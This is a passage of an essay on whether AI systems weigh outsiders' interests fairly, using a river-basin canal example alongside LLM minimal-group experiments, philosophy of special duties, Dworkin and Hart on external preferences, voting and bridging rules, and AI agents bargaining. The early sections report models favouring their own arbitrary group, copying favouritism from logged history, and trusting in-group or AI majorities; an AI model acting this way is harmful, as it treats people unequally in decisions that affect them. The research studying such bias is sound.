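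This effect is more worrying if a mere label can produce it. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested this on 18 models with a version of Tajfel's minimal-group experiment. Eight AI agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, and each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agents couldn't keep any points for themselves, as in Tajfel's experiment.

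Many models discriminated heavily. With GPT-4.1 mini, the label alone added 6.2 points to the gap between insider and outsider, roughly an 8–2 split. That is nearly twice the gap among the Michigan students, even though the students had chatted with their groups. But when Chen let the agents keep points for themselves, the label's effect fell to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 mini, and it also fell for every other model that had shown a large effect. Earlier studies of minimal groups in language models probably overstated the bias, because in all of them the models gave up nothing by giving.

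Three of the newest models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no label effect in either version. They nearly always split the points evenly.

Chen then gave each agent a log of ten earlier rounds. When the log showed each group favouring its own members, most models did the same, and they also favoured strangers who had their group's label. When the log showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, every model favoured outsiders. The table gives the gap in points for the three even-handed models and GPT-4.1 mini. Positive numbers mean the agent favoured its own group.

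| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had seen and had no attachment to their group, which fits the results well. It also means that an even split in a test with no examples of favouritism is weak reassurance about a system that will read real records. A river assistant that studied thirty years of records of upstream towns looking after one another might operate the gates the same way. Models can avoid copying favouritism, as Opus 5.5 did, but Chen couldn't explain why it did.

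Information about individuals often outweighed group membership. When the log showed a stingy insider and a generous outsider, most models gave more to the outsider, while the smallest ones favored the insider. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history for GPT-4.1 mini, but not for the nine stronger models. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Benevolent Dictators?* that the results of dictator games with language models can change with small differences in the prompt.

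Group labels affect models' trust as well as their generosity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels, models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.4% when the participants were labelled as members of the model's own arbitrary group, and fell to 4.2% when they were labelled as members of the other group. Asking the models to reason first removed most of the difference. The experiment measured trust rather than concern for others' welfare, but an assistant that dismissed Southern reports of drought could still harm the South.

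AI systems might also treat one another as an in-group, though the evidence is mixed. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a wrong majority more often when it consisted of AI systems (17.4%) than humans (11.8%). But Martorell and colleagues found that the odds of a model refusing a request that would shift power roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. Models may be more likely to accept other AI systems' answers but less likely to help them gain power.

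### The missing measurement

Nobody has measured λ, the rate at which a system trades an outsider's gain against an insider's, for a deployed AI system. The tests above measure tone, refusals, trust, points and verdicts on disputes instead. Points come closest to λ, but a system that always splits them 5–5 may be following a habit of fairness that wouldn't guide its decision about the canal.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a possible method, which is to present a model with many choices and find the values that best explain them. With the river assistant, one could keep the Northerners' gain from the canal at 1 each and vary the Southerners' loss. If the assistant, acting for the North, switches from building to refusing when each Southerner's loss reaches L, then

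λ = 60 ÷ (40 × L) = 1.5 ÷ L

An impartial assistant would switch at a loss of 1.5, one with a λ of 0.5 would switch at 3, and one with a λ of 0 would never switch.

Researchers could help separate the three sources of bias by running the test on the base model, on the post-trained model, and again with a prompt that names the North as the model's client. Testing the base model may be the hardest step, since base models don't always answer questions. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, one base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of less than 0.1%.

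## Should preferences about outsiders be left out of the count?

Adding up everything people want gives extra weight to members of large, loyal groups. Ignoring what people want for others would fix this and stop the canal, but it would discard a Northerner's loyalty to her neighbours, which many people consider a virtue, along with her indifference to the South.

### Is favouring one's own a mistake?

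The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from the point of view of the universe, no one's good matters more than anyone else's. In 1972, Peter Singer argued from a similar idea that if you ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, you also ought to help a starving child abroad when doing so requires no greater sacrifice, because distance doesn't change how badly the child needs help. On this view, a λ below 1 is a bias.

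Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, retells a case that William Godwin used in 1793 to defend impartiality. Your house is on fire, and you have time to rescue either a great public benefactor or your mother. Godwin would have rescued the benefactor. He asked "what magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that could justify doing otherwise. Few readers have agreed, and philosophers now use the story mostly as an argument against him.

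Bernard Williams thought that even looking for a justification could be a mistake. He said that a man who rescues his wife because she is his wife, and also because morality permits husbands to do so, has had "one thought too many". For Williams, attachments to particular people and projects give people lives of their own, and morality can't reasonably require people to set them aside whenever doing so would increase the overall good. Goodin replies that such arguments are strongest for personal ties and very weak for shared race or nationality. A farmer may build her life around her children, but she is unlikely to build it around everyone who lives upstream of a certain bend in the river.

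David Miller disagrees about nations, arguing that compatriots share an identity and a history of mutual obligation, and that belonging to such a community can itself create duties, much as belonging to a family does. Samuel Scheffler, in *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994), calls these associative duties. He classes them, along with the duties that promises create, as special duties, which he contrasts with the general duties we have to everyone.

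*Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* describes the resulting conflict using three people. A can help either B, who is close to A, or C, who needs help more. Equality favours helping C, but A's special responsibility favours helping B. Scheffler looks for a middle position that keeps both. He also takes seriously the complaint that associative duties further benefit people who already belong to fortunate groups.

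Goodin himself holds that we have the same general duties to everyone but carry them out better if we divide the work. The blog Atheist Ethicist (2018) compares this to a beach where each lifeguard is responsible for particular swimmers. States likewise look after their own citizens "merely as an administrative device for discharging our general duties more efficiently". A lifeguard who watches the left side of the beach doesn't think its swimmers are worth more, and if nobody is watching the right side, she can't ignore someone drowning there. Goodin concludes that each state needs enough resources to look after its people, and that refugees, who have no state to protect them, remain everyone's responsibility. If he is right, Northern officials may put Northern fields first, as long as someone capable is looking after the South and the lake.

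He also lists ways in which the law requires more care for foreigners than for compatriots. A state may dam or divert a river within its territory to the disadvantage of citizens downstream, but customary international law forbids it to do the same to foreigners across the border. American law capped a nuclear reactor operator's liability for an accident at $560 million, but the cap would not have limited what Canadians could recover if a reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada.

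Many defenders of special duties similarly think that we should help compatriots first but that the duty not to harm extends to everyone. So a loyal Northerner could oppose the canal because it harms the South and still think the North should spend its own money on Northerners. Her neighbours might reply that the water belongs to the North and that keeping it harms nobody, but then they are arguing about who owns the river, not about how much Southerners matter.

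### A father and a nurse

Nearly everyone accepts that a father may look after his own child before a stranger's. It might therefore seem that an AI system serving many families should give his preference some weight, since the preference is legitimate and the system's job is to satisfy legitimate preferences.

Suppose a school nurse has one dose of medicine and two sick children, Ana and Ben. Ana's father wants Ana to have it, and Ben's mother wants Ben to. Both parents are entitled to their preference, but if the nurse counts them equally, they cancel out and she can give the dose to whichever child is sicker. If she counts everyone who loves each child, Ana may get it because she has four aunts. People who defend parental loyalty rarely think that extra aunts give a child a better claim to medicine. The father may favour Ana because he is her father, but the nurse has no such tie to her.

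In a 1976 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Ronald Dworkin imagines having two sick children and caring much more for one of them. He writes that giving the medicine to his favourite, even if the other child needed it more, would be rational but would not treat the two as equals.

This argument does not rule out all partiality. Ana's father can hire a lawyer, who may be as partial to her as he is, so the argument is no objection to an AI agent that openly negotiates for the upstream towns. The nurse should also let him sit by Ana's bed. An assistant that divides the water impartially can still let every farmer give part of her share to a neighbour.

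The fishing families are a harder case, because only the towns installed the assistant. Someone who shares Miller's view might call it the towns' agent, as a government is its citizens' agent. The comparison with the nurse shows only that the assistant shouldn't favour one of the groups it serves over another, so protecting the families needs a different justification, such as the duty not to harm people downstream.

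The aunts would also grieve if Ana died, and a nurse who wanted to minimise suffering could not dismiss their grief just because it was about somebody else. This is probably the best reason to count what people want for others.

### Dworkin's filter and Hart's reply

The best-known argument against counting preferences about outsiders comes from Dworkin's 1976 article in The New York Review of Books, which compares two rejected law school applicants. The University of Texas turned down Sweatt, who applied in 1945, because state law allowed only white students. The University of Washington turned down DeFunis, who applied in 1970, although his scores would have got him in if he had belonged to one of the minorities it was trying to recruit. Dworkin thought only Sweatt had suffered an injustice. But both universities could say their policy benefited the community as a whole. Texas might have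 pointed out that firms wouldn't hire black lawyers, or that gifts from former students would fall if it admitted a black student.

Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone gets himself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant's preference for segregation is personal if he wants to face less competition, and external if he holds it because he despises black people. If external preferences count, someone's chances depend on how much others like or respect him as well as on their competing needs. Dworkin thought this corrupted utilitarianism's promise to count everybody equally, which was what made it attractive.

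Dworkin's filter removes kind preferences about other people as well as contemptuous ones. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty residents would use the pool, 45 would use the theatre, and the other 15 would use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes. If everyone votes, the pool wins by 55 to 45. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because a swimmer benefits from her own preference and also from somebody else's wish that she get what she wants. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins by 45 to 40.

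In a 1979 essay reprinted in *Rights* (Nino, 1992), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody in such a vote counts twice. The people who admire athletes have one vote each, and ignoring them would be "undercounting". Hart's own example was the 1967 reform of England's law against homosexual relationships. Support from heterosexuals with nothing to gain may have decided the outcome, and Dworkin's filter would have excluded it. But the filter would also have excluded opponents with nothing personal at stake, so the reform might have passed more easily with the filter.

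Dworkin and Hart were counting different things. Each voter counts once in the pool vote, as Hart says, but more votes support a swimmer's enjoyment than a theatregoer's, as Dworkin says. Likewise, everyone in the basin has one voice, but more people support a Northerner's harvest. Giving each harvest equal weight seems more important in a decision about water, which changes people's harvests, while giving each opinion equal weight may matter more in a decision about what the law should say.

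Hart also denied that losing such a vote is an insult. It may tell the losers only that "You and your supporters are too few", and they can try to win people over. This argument is fair when opinions shift, as they did in England. It is weaker for the Southerners, who will still number 40 after every debate. Hart conceded that prejudice can turn a majority into a bloc that never listens to the minority.

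Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, agrees with Hart that the charge of double counting assumes what it needs to prove, since counting the athletes' admirers is excessive only if those admirers shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he meant "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it.

Dworkin also made a separate argument about political preferences. A Nazi wants Jews' preferences to count for less, while a utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences count equally. Dworkin thought a utilitarian who tries to satisfy the Nazi's preference contradicts himself. Chang doubts this, because someone can think a view false and still count the satisfaction of the people who hold it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) adds that if the Nazi's preference won a utilitarian count, it would win on utilitarian grounds, which would undermine the Nazi's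 own claim to be right. So there may be no contradiction, but Chang thinks the utilitarian would be in an awkward position, sacrificing some people's interests to satisfy a theory he believes is false.

### From malice to warmth

Harsanyi proposed a narrower filter that would remove only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In the passage that Chang quotes, he argues that our duties to one another rest on general goodwill, and that my goodwill towards you can't oblige me to help you hurt somebody else. On his view, you remain a member of the moral community, but your hostile preferences aren't counted.

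Some utilitarians see no need to exclude hostile preferences because victims lose more than their persecutors gain. R. M. Hare dismissed counterexamples as fantastic. Chang replies that even mild hatred can outweigh the victims' loss if enough people share it. If a family loses 1,000 units of utility by being expelled and each hostile resident gains 1, expulsion increases total utility once there are more than 1,000 hostile residents. Halving the weight on hostility only raises the threshold to 2,000, so Chang would exclude it entirely.

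In a 1986 essay, Goodin called leaving out such preferences "laundering". He argued that our reason for combining people's preferences already limits which ones can count. If the reason is that everyone matters equally, it makes little sense to include a wish that some people should matter less.

Chang's hardest case is a white man who is pleased when black people do well, but more pleased when white people do, because he identifies more readily with white people. He isn't defending a political theory, so Dworkin's argument about contradiction doesn't apply to him. He wishes nobody harm, so a filter for malice wouldn't exclude his preference. But if most people are white and many of them feel this way, public policy will favour white people. The same problem arises in the basin, where the canal still goes ahead at λ = 0.1 even though everyone wishes the other side well.

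Chang would exclude this preference too. Counting preferences was meant to give equal weight to everyone's interests, and including people's uneven sympathies would make the result partial again. Harsanyi came to a similar view. He originally counted the extra concern people have for family and friends, but in 1988 he endorsed leaving out all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

Even so, Chang thinks Dworkin's filter can remove too much. Some environmentalists recycle out of conviction and find it satisfying. A planner who ignored that satisfaction would see only wasted effort and might try to discourage them from recycling. Chang would therefore count a moral view when it concerns how someone wants to live, and exclude it when it concerns how others should live or what they should get.

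### The case for counting everything

Charles Manski, in *What is the general Welfare?*, objects that economists who leave out concern for others often replace the public's values with their own. People may care about inequality, fair legal procedures, future generations or other species, and he thinks a measure of social welfare should reflect all of this. He accepts that such a measure could also reflect antipathy, including some people's wish to discriminate.

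Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whose work Chang criticises, also want to count every preference. In their example, an opera singer would not perform for the fee alone but enjoys pleasing an audience. A theory that ignores her pleasure because it is about other people implies that she should stay at home. Excluding external preferences can also rule out an option that everyone prefers, a conflict between liberty and unanimity that Amartya Sen identified.

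Manski is right that somebody has to decide that a preference for fair trials is acceptable and a preference for fewer Southerners is not, and that the result will depend on that person's values. But counting every preference isn't neutral either, because it favours members of large groups. A designer who refuses to filter has still chosen a method that disadvantages the Southerners, who might reasonably object.

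### Three filters and the canal

A designer could remove only hostility by treating any negative λ as 0. She could go further and reset everyone's λ to 1, or count only personal preferences. The table shows each method's total for the canal.

| Actual λ | No filter | Hostility removed | λ reset to 1 | Personal preferences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −800 | −800 | −2,000 | −20 |
| 0.1 | +160 | +160 | −2,000 | −20 |
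| 0 | +400 | +400 | −2,000 | −20 |
| −0.5 | +1,600 | +400 | −2,000 | −20 |

Removing hostility from the count never stops the canal, because indifference is enough to approve it. Removing hostility does help with the well, which would benefit the South without making the North worse off. In a vote, 60 hostile Northerners would defeat the well, but it would pass by 40 to 0 if their hostility were left out.

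Resetting λ to 1 and keeping only personal preferences always lead to the same decision on the canal, because the first counts each harvest 100 times and the second counts each once. The two methods differ in how they treat people who have no vote. Suppose 20 non-voters fish on the lake, and draining it would give each of the 100 voters a gain of 1 and each fisher a loss of 10, for a net loss of 100. If the assistant resets λ to 1, every voter's concern covers the fishers in full, so it leaves the lake alone. If it counts only the voters' personal preferences, it counts 100 gains and no losses, so it drains the lake.

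The fishers would probably have been better off with no filter. If voters care about them as much as about other outsiders, the unfiltered total for draining the lake is negative whenever λ is above about 0.34. At the λ of roughly 0.6 that the 60-country survey implies, the voters' concern would have saved the lake. Children are in a similar position, since they don't vote and depend on what their parents want for them. A designer who wants to count only personal preferences therefore needs to first give standing to everyone affected, and find representatives for those who can't speak for themselves.

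Filtering can also discard generosity towards people who do have a vote. Michael Winger, a lawyer who wrote to The New York Review of Books about Dworkin's article, objected that arguments for welfare or charity must depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied that a welfare programme should be justified on its merits, either because it satisfies personal preferences better than the alternatives or because fairness requires it. Neither reason depends on how popular the programme is.

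Whether this reply works depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose 80 residents would each have to pay 1 to supply clean water to 20 poor residents, who would each gain a benefit worth 5. Adding up personal preferences gives 100 − 80 = +20, so the project goes ahead, as Dworkin would hope. If people vote on their personal interests alone, it loses by 80 to 20. In an ordinary vote, it would pass if 31 of the 80 supported it out of generosity. If the assistant adds up benefits measured by what people can pay, and the poor can afford only 3 each, the total is 60 − 80 = −20.

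Resetting λ to 1 keeps concern for the poor, but it attributes to people a concern they may not have. The assistant would record a Northerner as an opponent of the canal even if she sincerely believes her town owes its water to its own children. The decision may well be right, but it no longer follows from what she wants. It is closer to what she would want under Harsanyi's test, if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the basin.

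### Asking a different question

A developer can also avoid some external preferences by asking narrower questions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that the answers a training method elicits may reflect neither people's own welfare nor their all-things-considered preferences. They imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes. Their combined answers would be a reasonable guide to how much they would enjoy the chatbot but a poor guide to whether it is acceptable overall, since they might also think writers have a right to object.

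The raters who train chatbots often answer another kind of question, such as which of two responses is less harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard the answers as judgements about a standard rather than personal wishes. This is promising because a Northerner can recognise that an answer would harm the South even if she doesn't care. But if most raters fail to notice insults to a minority, the chatbot will probably fail to detect them too. Filtering out external preferences can't correct this, because the raters may wish the minority well and still not see the harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it.

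They would go further and stop treating preferences as the target. On their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, and the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for example, might refuse a request to harm someone else. The designers of the river assistant could then ask the towns and the fishing families what a fair water manager would do, instead of what each wants from the river. The answers might still be partisan, because a Northerner can sincerely believe that a fair water manager puts the towns that pay for it first.

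### Reading motives from choices

To filter a preference, the assistant has to know which part of it is external, and people's choices rarely show this. Suppose four Northerners vote for the canal:

- Nora cares only about her own field, which the canal would irrigate.
- Olga is loyal to the North. She counts Southerners at 0.7, which is just low enough for her to favour the canal.
- Petra is impartial but thinks that each Southerner would lose only 1, so she expects a net gain of 20.
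- Rosa has no field, but expects her neighbours to support her next project if she supports theirs.

A filter that kept only personal preferences should leave Nora's vote unchanged and discard most of Olga's motives. Petra needs better information rather than a filter. Rosa's motive is personal, although she looks like the most loyal of the four.

Changing the choice can tell some of them apart. If the canal bypassed Nora's field, she would lose interest, but Olga would not. If Petra learned what the South would really lose, she would change her mind. Telling Olga from Rosa is harder, because both would support a canal that did nothing for them. That would take a decision in which the neighbours could not return the favour. Yamagishi and colleagues created one by giving some participants a fixed payment. Thirty years of ordinary decisions about water would give an assistant few such cases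 to learn from.

Economists have spent decades on an easier version of this problem, trying to infer how people weigh income against leisure from the hours they work. That choice need not involve concern for anyone else, yet Manski concludes in *What is the general Welfare?* that economists still know too little about these preferences to judge tax policies with confidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out absurd readings of people's behaviour, such as the reading that people are trying to get what they least want.

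Asking people directly helps only if they answer honestly. Once Northerners know that only personal preferences count, one who dislikes Southerners can say that she would be unhappy living near them, and this may be true. Dworkin discusses a white student who wants white classmates. This preference is about his own daily life, but he may have it only because he holds black people in contempt. Dworkin concludes that where prejudice is widespread, no practical test can separate the personal and external parts of such preferences.

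Prejudice can also affect facts that look neutral. Texas could have argued that training black lawyers was a poor investment when firms refused to hire them. Similarly, an assistant told to maximise farm income might send less water south because Northern shoppers won't buy Southern vegetables. It would consider only prices, so a filter on preferences would have nothing to remove.

Dworkin's remedy was to stop relying on the count in such cases and give people rights against decisions that external preferences have probably tipped. Hart thought it odd that people would then have fewer rights as their society became more tolerant. They would also need those rights less, but a Southerner might prefer a right that didn't depend on what Northerners currently thought of her.

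## Can a different voting or bargaining rule solve it?

A designer who can't tell why people want what they want could leave their preferences alone and change the rule that combines them. Several rules would stop the canal, but some would also stop projects that do far more good than harm, and none protects people whose interests it doesn't count.

### When voters care about everyone

Majority rule goes wrong in the basin because a vote doesn't show how much the voter has at stake. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) shows that this missing information matters much less if voters care even slightly about society as a whole. The paper measures a voter's public spirit with a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. When she ranks the options, she gives a weight of 1 − γ to her own benefit and γ to the average benefit of all voters.

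In the paper's opening example, 50 voters each get a benefit of 1 from option a and nothing from option b, while the other 50 each get 100 from b and nothing from a. If everyone votes for the option that benefits them, the vote is tied and a tie-break could choose a, even though b does 100 times as much good. But the average benefit is 0.5 from a and 50 from b, so a's supporters would switch to b if their γ were above about 0.02.

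Flanigan and colleagues measure the damage a rule can do by dividing the total benefit of the best option by that of the winner. If voters are selfish, this ratio has no upper limit under any rule that uses only rankings and leaves nothing to chance. If they are public-spirited, some rules do have a limit. Copeland's rule chooses the option that wins the most head-to-head majority votes, and its limit is

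(2(1 − γ) ÷ γ + 1)²

where γ is the public spirit of the least public-spirited voter. The limit is 9 at γ = 0.5 and 361 at γ = 0.1. These are worst cases, and no smaller limit would be correct.

The proof uses the fact that a voter who gives society some weight will rank a above b, when b would do more for society, only if her personal gain from a outweighs society's loss in her ranking. Her benefit is part of a's total, so the more voters rank a above b, the larger that total must be. An option that wins a majority against b therefore can't be much worse than b. The formula has a square because a Copeland winner may beat the best option only indirectly, through a third option, and welfare can fall at both steps.

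The choice of rule matters most when there are many options. If γ is 0.5 and there are 100 options, the limit for plurality rule, which counts only first choices, is 101, while Copeland's is still 9. More public spirit never makes Copeland's worst case worse, but it can make a particular election worse. For example, the best option might be winning when voters who have become more public-spirited all move the second-best option above the third. Under any reasonable rule, this will sometimes make the second-best option win instead.

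### When public spirit stops at the boundary

Now suppose every Northerner is devoted to the North and has a λ of 0. One option gives each Northerner 0.01 and the Southerners nothing, while another gives each Southerner 100 and the Northerners nothing. The Northerners vote for the first, so the basin gains 0.6 in total instead of 4,000. A λ of 0.0002 would be enough to reverse this vote. If λ stays at 0, raising the Southerners' stake raises the loss without limit, however much Northerners care about one another.

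Flanigan and colleagues show that a weaker form of the guarantee for Copeland's rule still holds if fewer than half of the voters have no public spirit. If 40% have none and the rest have a γ of 0.5, the limit rises from 9 to 121. The weaker guarantee would therefore hold in the basin with 40 parochial Southerners, but not with 60 parochial Northerners.

The guarantee also holds if voters undercount outsiders rather than ignore them. Suppose γ is 0.5 for everyone, but voters multiply the other group's benefits by λ when they judge what is good for society. By the same reasoning as in the proof, the limit becomes 9 ÷ λ², which is 36 at λ = 0.5 and 900 at λ = 0.1. If voters ignore outsiders entirely (λ = 0), there is no limit. A little concern for outsiders rules out the most extreme losses, but it doesn't prevent ordinary ones like the canal.

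### Giving the smaller group a block

Other rules are meant to protect the smaller group whatever the larger one thinks of it. Suppose everyone in the basin currently has 10 units of benefit. The canal would then leave each Northerner with 11 and each Southerner with 8.

Maximin chooses the option under which the worst-off person has the most. The canal would lower that minimum from 10 to 8, so it loses under maximin. The Nash product, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies the groups' average benefits. The canal scores 11 × 8 = 88 and leaving things alone scores 10 × 10 = 100, so the canal loses under this rule too.

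A rule can also require approval from both groups. On the online platform Polis, people post comments and vote on each other's comments. Its software sorts the voters into groups with similar opinions, estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a comment, and multiplies these estimates to get the comment's score. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, even a small group can keep a comment's score low if its members are united against the comment. If all the Northerners and none of the Southerners wanted the canal, it would score about 0.02, whereas a compromise that three-quarters of each group liked would score about 0.55. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group as the score, which would be 0 for the canal.

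A supermajority rule is cruder but easier to explain. If a project needs two-thirds of the votes, 60 Northerners can't approve the canal on their own, but they could if there were 70 of them and only 30 Southerners.

### What a block costs

Suppose the North also proposes a reservoir that would benefit each Northerner by 5 and harm each Southerner by 1. The North would gain 300 and the South would lose 40, for a net gain of 260.

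The reservoir fails under maximin because it would lower the minimum from 10 to 9, and it would still fail if each Northerner gained 5,000. It passes under the Nash product, since 15 × 9 = 135 is more than 100. If both groups must approve it, the result depends on λ. A Southerner values the reservoir at 300λ − 40, so she supports it if her λ is above about 0.13.

| Rule | Canal (+1 North, −2 South) | Reservoir (+5 North, −1 South) |
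|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, λ = 0 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Sum of everyone's own benefits | Rejects | Accepts |
| Maximin | Rejects | Rejects |
| Nash product of group averages | Rejects (88 against 100) | Accepts (135 against 100) |
| Two-thirds vote, λ = 0 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Approval from both groups, λ = 0 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Approval from both groups, λ = 0.2 | Rejects | Accepts |

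The 60-country survey implies a λ of roughly 0.6. At that level, Southerners would gladly accept a small loss so that Northerners could gain a lot, and requiring both groups' approval would work well. This rule works badly when neither group cares about the other, which is when the smaller group most needs protection.

The Nash product gives the right result for both projects, but this depends partly on where its scale starts. If everyone currently had 1 unit instead of 10, the reservoir would leave the Southerners with 0, and the product would be 0 too. The reservoir passes only if everyone starts with more than 1.25 units, while the canal fails wherever the scale starts. The result also depends on how much weight each group gets. The smaller canal gives each Northerner 1 unit and takes 1 from each Southerner. With equal weights, it scores 11 × 9 = 99, just below the current 100, so it fails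 although it would do more good than harm. It passes if each group is weighted by its size.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes the sum, the Nash product and maximin as three settings of one formula. A number α sets how strongly the formula favours the worst-off. An α of 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the Nash product and infinity gives maximin. If North and South count equally, the reservoir passes until α reaches about 7, so it can pass even under a rule that strongly favours the worst-off.

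Moore and colleagues also tested which rule people find fairer. They asked online participants to pick the best compromise from three proposals affecting three equal groups. In one case, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the others, while another would save every group $51. The uneven proposal saves more in total, but the even one has the higher product. When the proposal with the highest total was not the one with the highest Nash product, participants strongly preferred the latter. Earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues cite found that people would rather maximise the total than the minimum, so a rule between those two aims may suit many people. But every group gained from every proposal in Moore and colleagues' experiment, so we can't tell from it whether participants would have accepted the reservoir.

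Maximin and the Nash product stop the canal here partly because the inputs are people's own benefits. If a designer used people's overall satisfaction instead, their preferences about outsiders would count again. Hostile Northerners could then use maximin to block the South's well, because the well would make them less satisfied.

### Which groups have to agree?

Requiring approval from both groups protects the Southerners only if the software puts them in their own group. Polis groups people by their votes. If most comments concern schools and taxes, it might sort people into two groups that are each 60% Northern. The canal would then have 60% approval in both groups and score 0.36, while a comment opposing it would score only 0.16. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

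*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) criticises Polis and Remesh for relying on one division of the participants. In the paper, "bridging" means winning support from people who otherwise disagree. Every comment divides people into those who agree with it and those who don't. The paper's method scores a comment by measuring its support on both sides of each division created by the other comments, then averaging the results.

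Averaging over several ways of dividing people makes the result less dependent on one choice of groups, but the other divisions can outweigh the one that matters. Suppose nine comments divide people in ways unrelated to the river, and one separates North from South. If the score for each division is the lower of the two approval rates, the canal averages 54% and opposition to it averages 36%. Averaging would help a minority that disagreed with the majority about many things, but not one with a single serious grievance.

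The largest bridging system in use is probably Community Notes, which X uses to decide whether to display users' corrections to misleading posts. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes an algorithm that attributes each rating partly to how helpful the note is, partly to how friendly the rater is, and partly to their biases. A note therefore gets little credit for pleasing people who share its slant. In the paper's simulations, the algorithm wrongly suppressed only about 1% of notes when everyone rated every note, but polarisation could make it much less reliable.

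Bridging works best on questions that don't divide people much. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that notes about scams and cryptocurrency fraud gain support easily, since people on both sides recognise a fraud. Notes on other topics often don't. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* examined almost two million notes and found that the vast majority never appeared, because raters who disagreed on an issue didn't reach a consensus. Misleading posts then stay uncorrected, just as the gates stay as they are when a water dispute goes undecided.

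People can also manipulate a rule that lets a group block proposals. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters, which would be 5 to 20 people in the basin, could suppress helpful notes. The paper also cites work showing that accounts can manipulate the system by feigning agreement across party lines. Similarly, a few Northerners could vote like Southerners on every other question, then supply the "Southern" support that the canal needs.

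### Giving each group a share of decisions

If each group can veto any proposal, a divided basin may never change anything. A proportional rule gives each group influence that matches its size. The simplest version is a lottery that picks one voter at random for each decision and adopts that voter's choice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under such a lottery, so it removes the incentive to seem parochial that people have when the assistant adds up preferences. But a sincere Northerner with a λ of 0 would still build the canal if the lottery chose her, and the canal would go ahead 60% of the time. The lottery ignores how much each side has at stake, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of welfare has no upper limit. The loss is worst when a small group has a strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak preference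 the other way. They didn't find this pattern in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and self-driving cars, so it may be rare. The river is a plausible exception if one dam could ruin the South.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a proportional rule for training AI systems. The rule uses people's comparisons of pairs of answers to infer how common each set of preferences could be, then gives each set a matching share of influence. It respects the Pareto principle and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. Developers can also shift the system from proportionality towards whichever answer beats each of the others in a majority vote. In the basin, that answer would usually be the North's favourite.

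### Letting AI agents bargain

The two groups could each appoint an AI agent and let the agents negotiate, with payments allowed. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues for agents that bargain on people's behalf. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient deal no matter who holds the legal rights at the start. Who pays whom still depends on those rights.

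In Nash's theory, the agents agree on the deal with the highest product of gains, where each side's gain is measured against what it would get if the talks failed. When payments are possible, this means splitting the joint gain equally. If the North needs the South's consent for the reservoir, it pays the South 170, and each side ends up 130 better off. If the North can build without consent, it has no reason to pay.

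The canal shows the problem more starkly. If the North may dig without permission, the fallback is +60 for the North and −80 for the South. Leaving the river alone is better by 20 in total, so the agents agree that the South will pay the North 70 not to dig. Each side is 10 better off than if the talks had failed, but each Southerner has paid 1.75 to avoid being harmed. The fallback determines who pays here, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a designer must specify it but usually leaves it implicit.

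Patience matters too, because a party that can wait can refuse a poor offer. In the standard model, the sides take turns making offers and the prize loses value with every round. If each round of delay reduces the prize's value by 1% for the North and 5% for the South, perhaps because Southern crops are dying, the North gets about five-sixths of it.

People may also do worse if extra water quickly loses its value to them. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, one party's satisfaction rises in proportion to its share of a pie, and the other's rises with the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first party two-thirds of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum possible satisfaction, reduces the first party's share to 62%.

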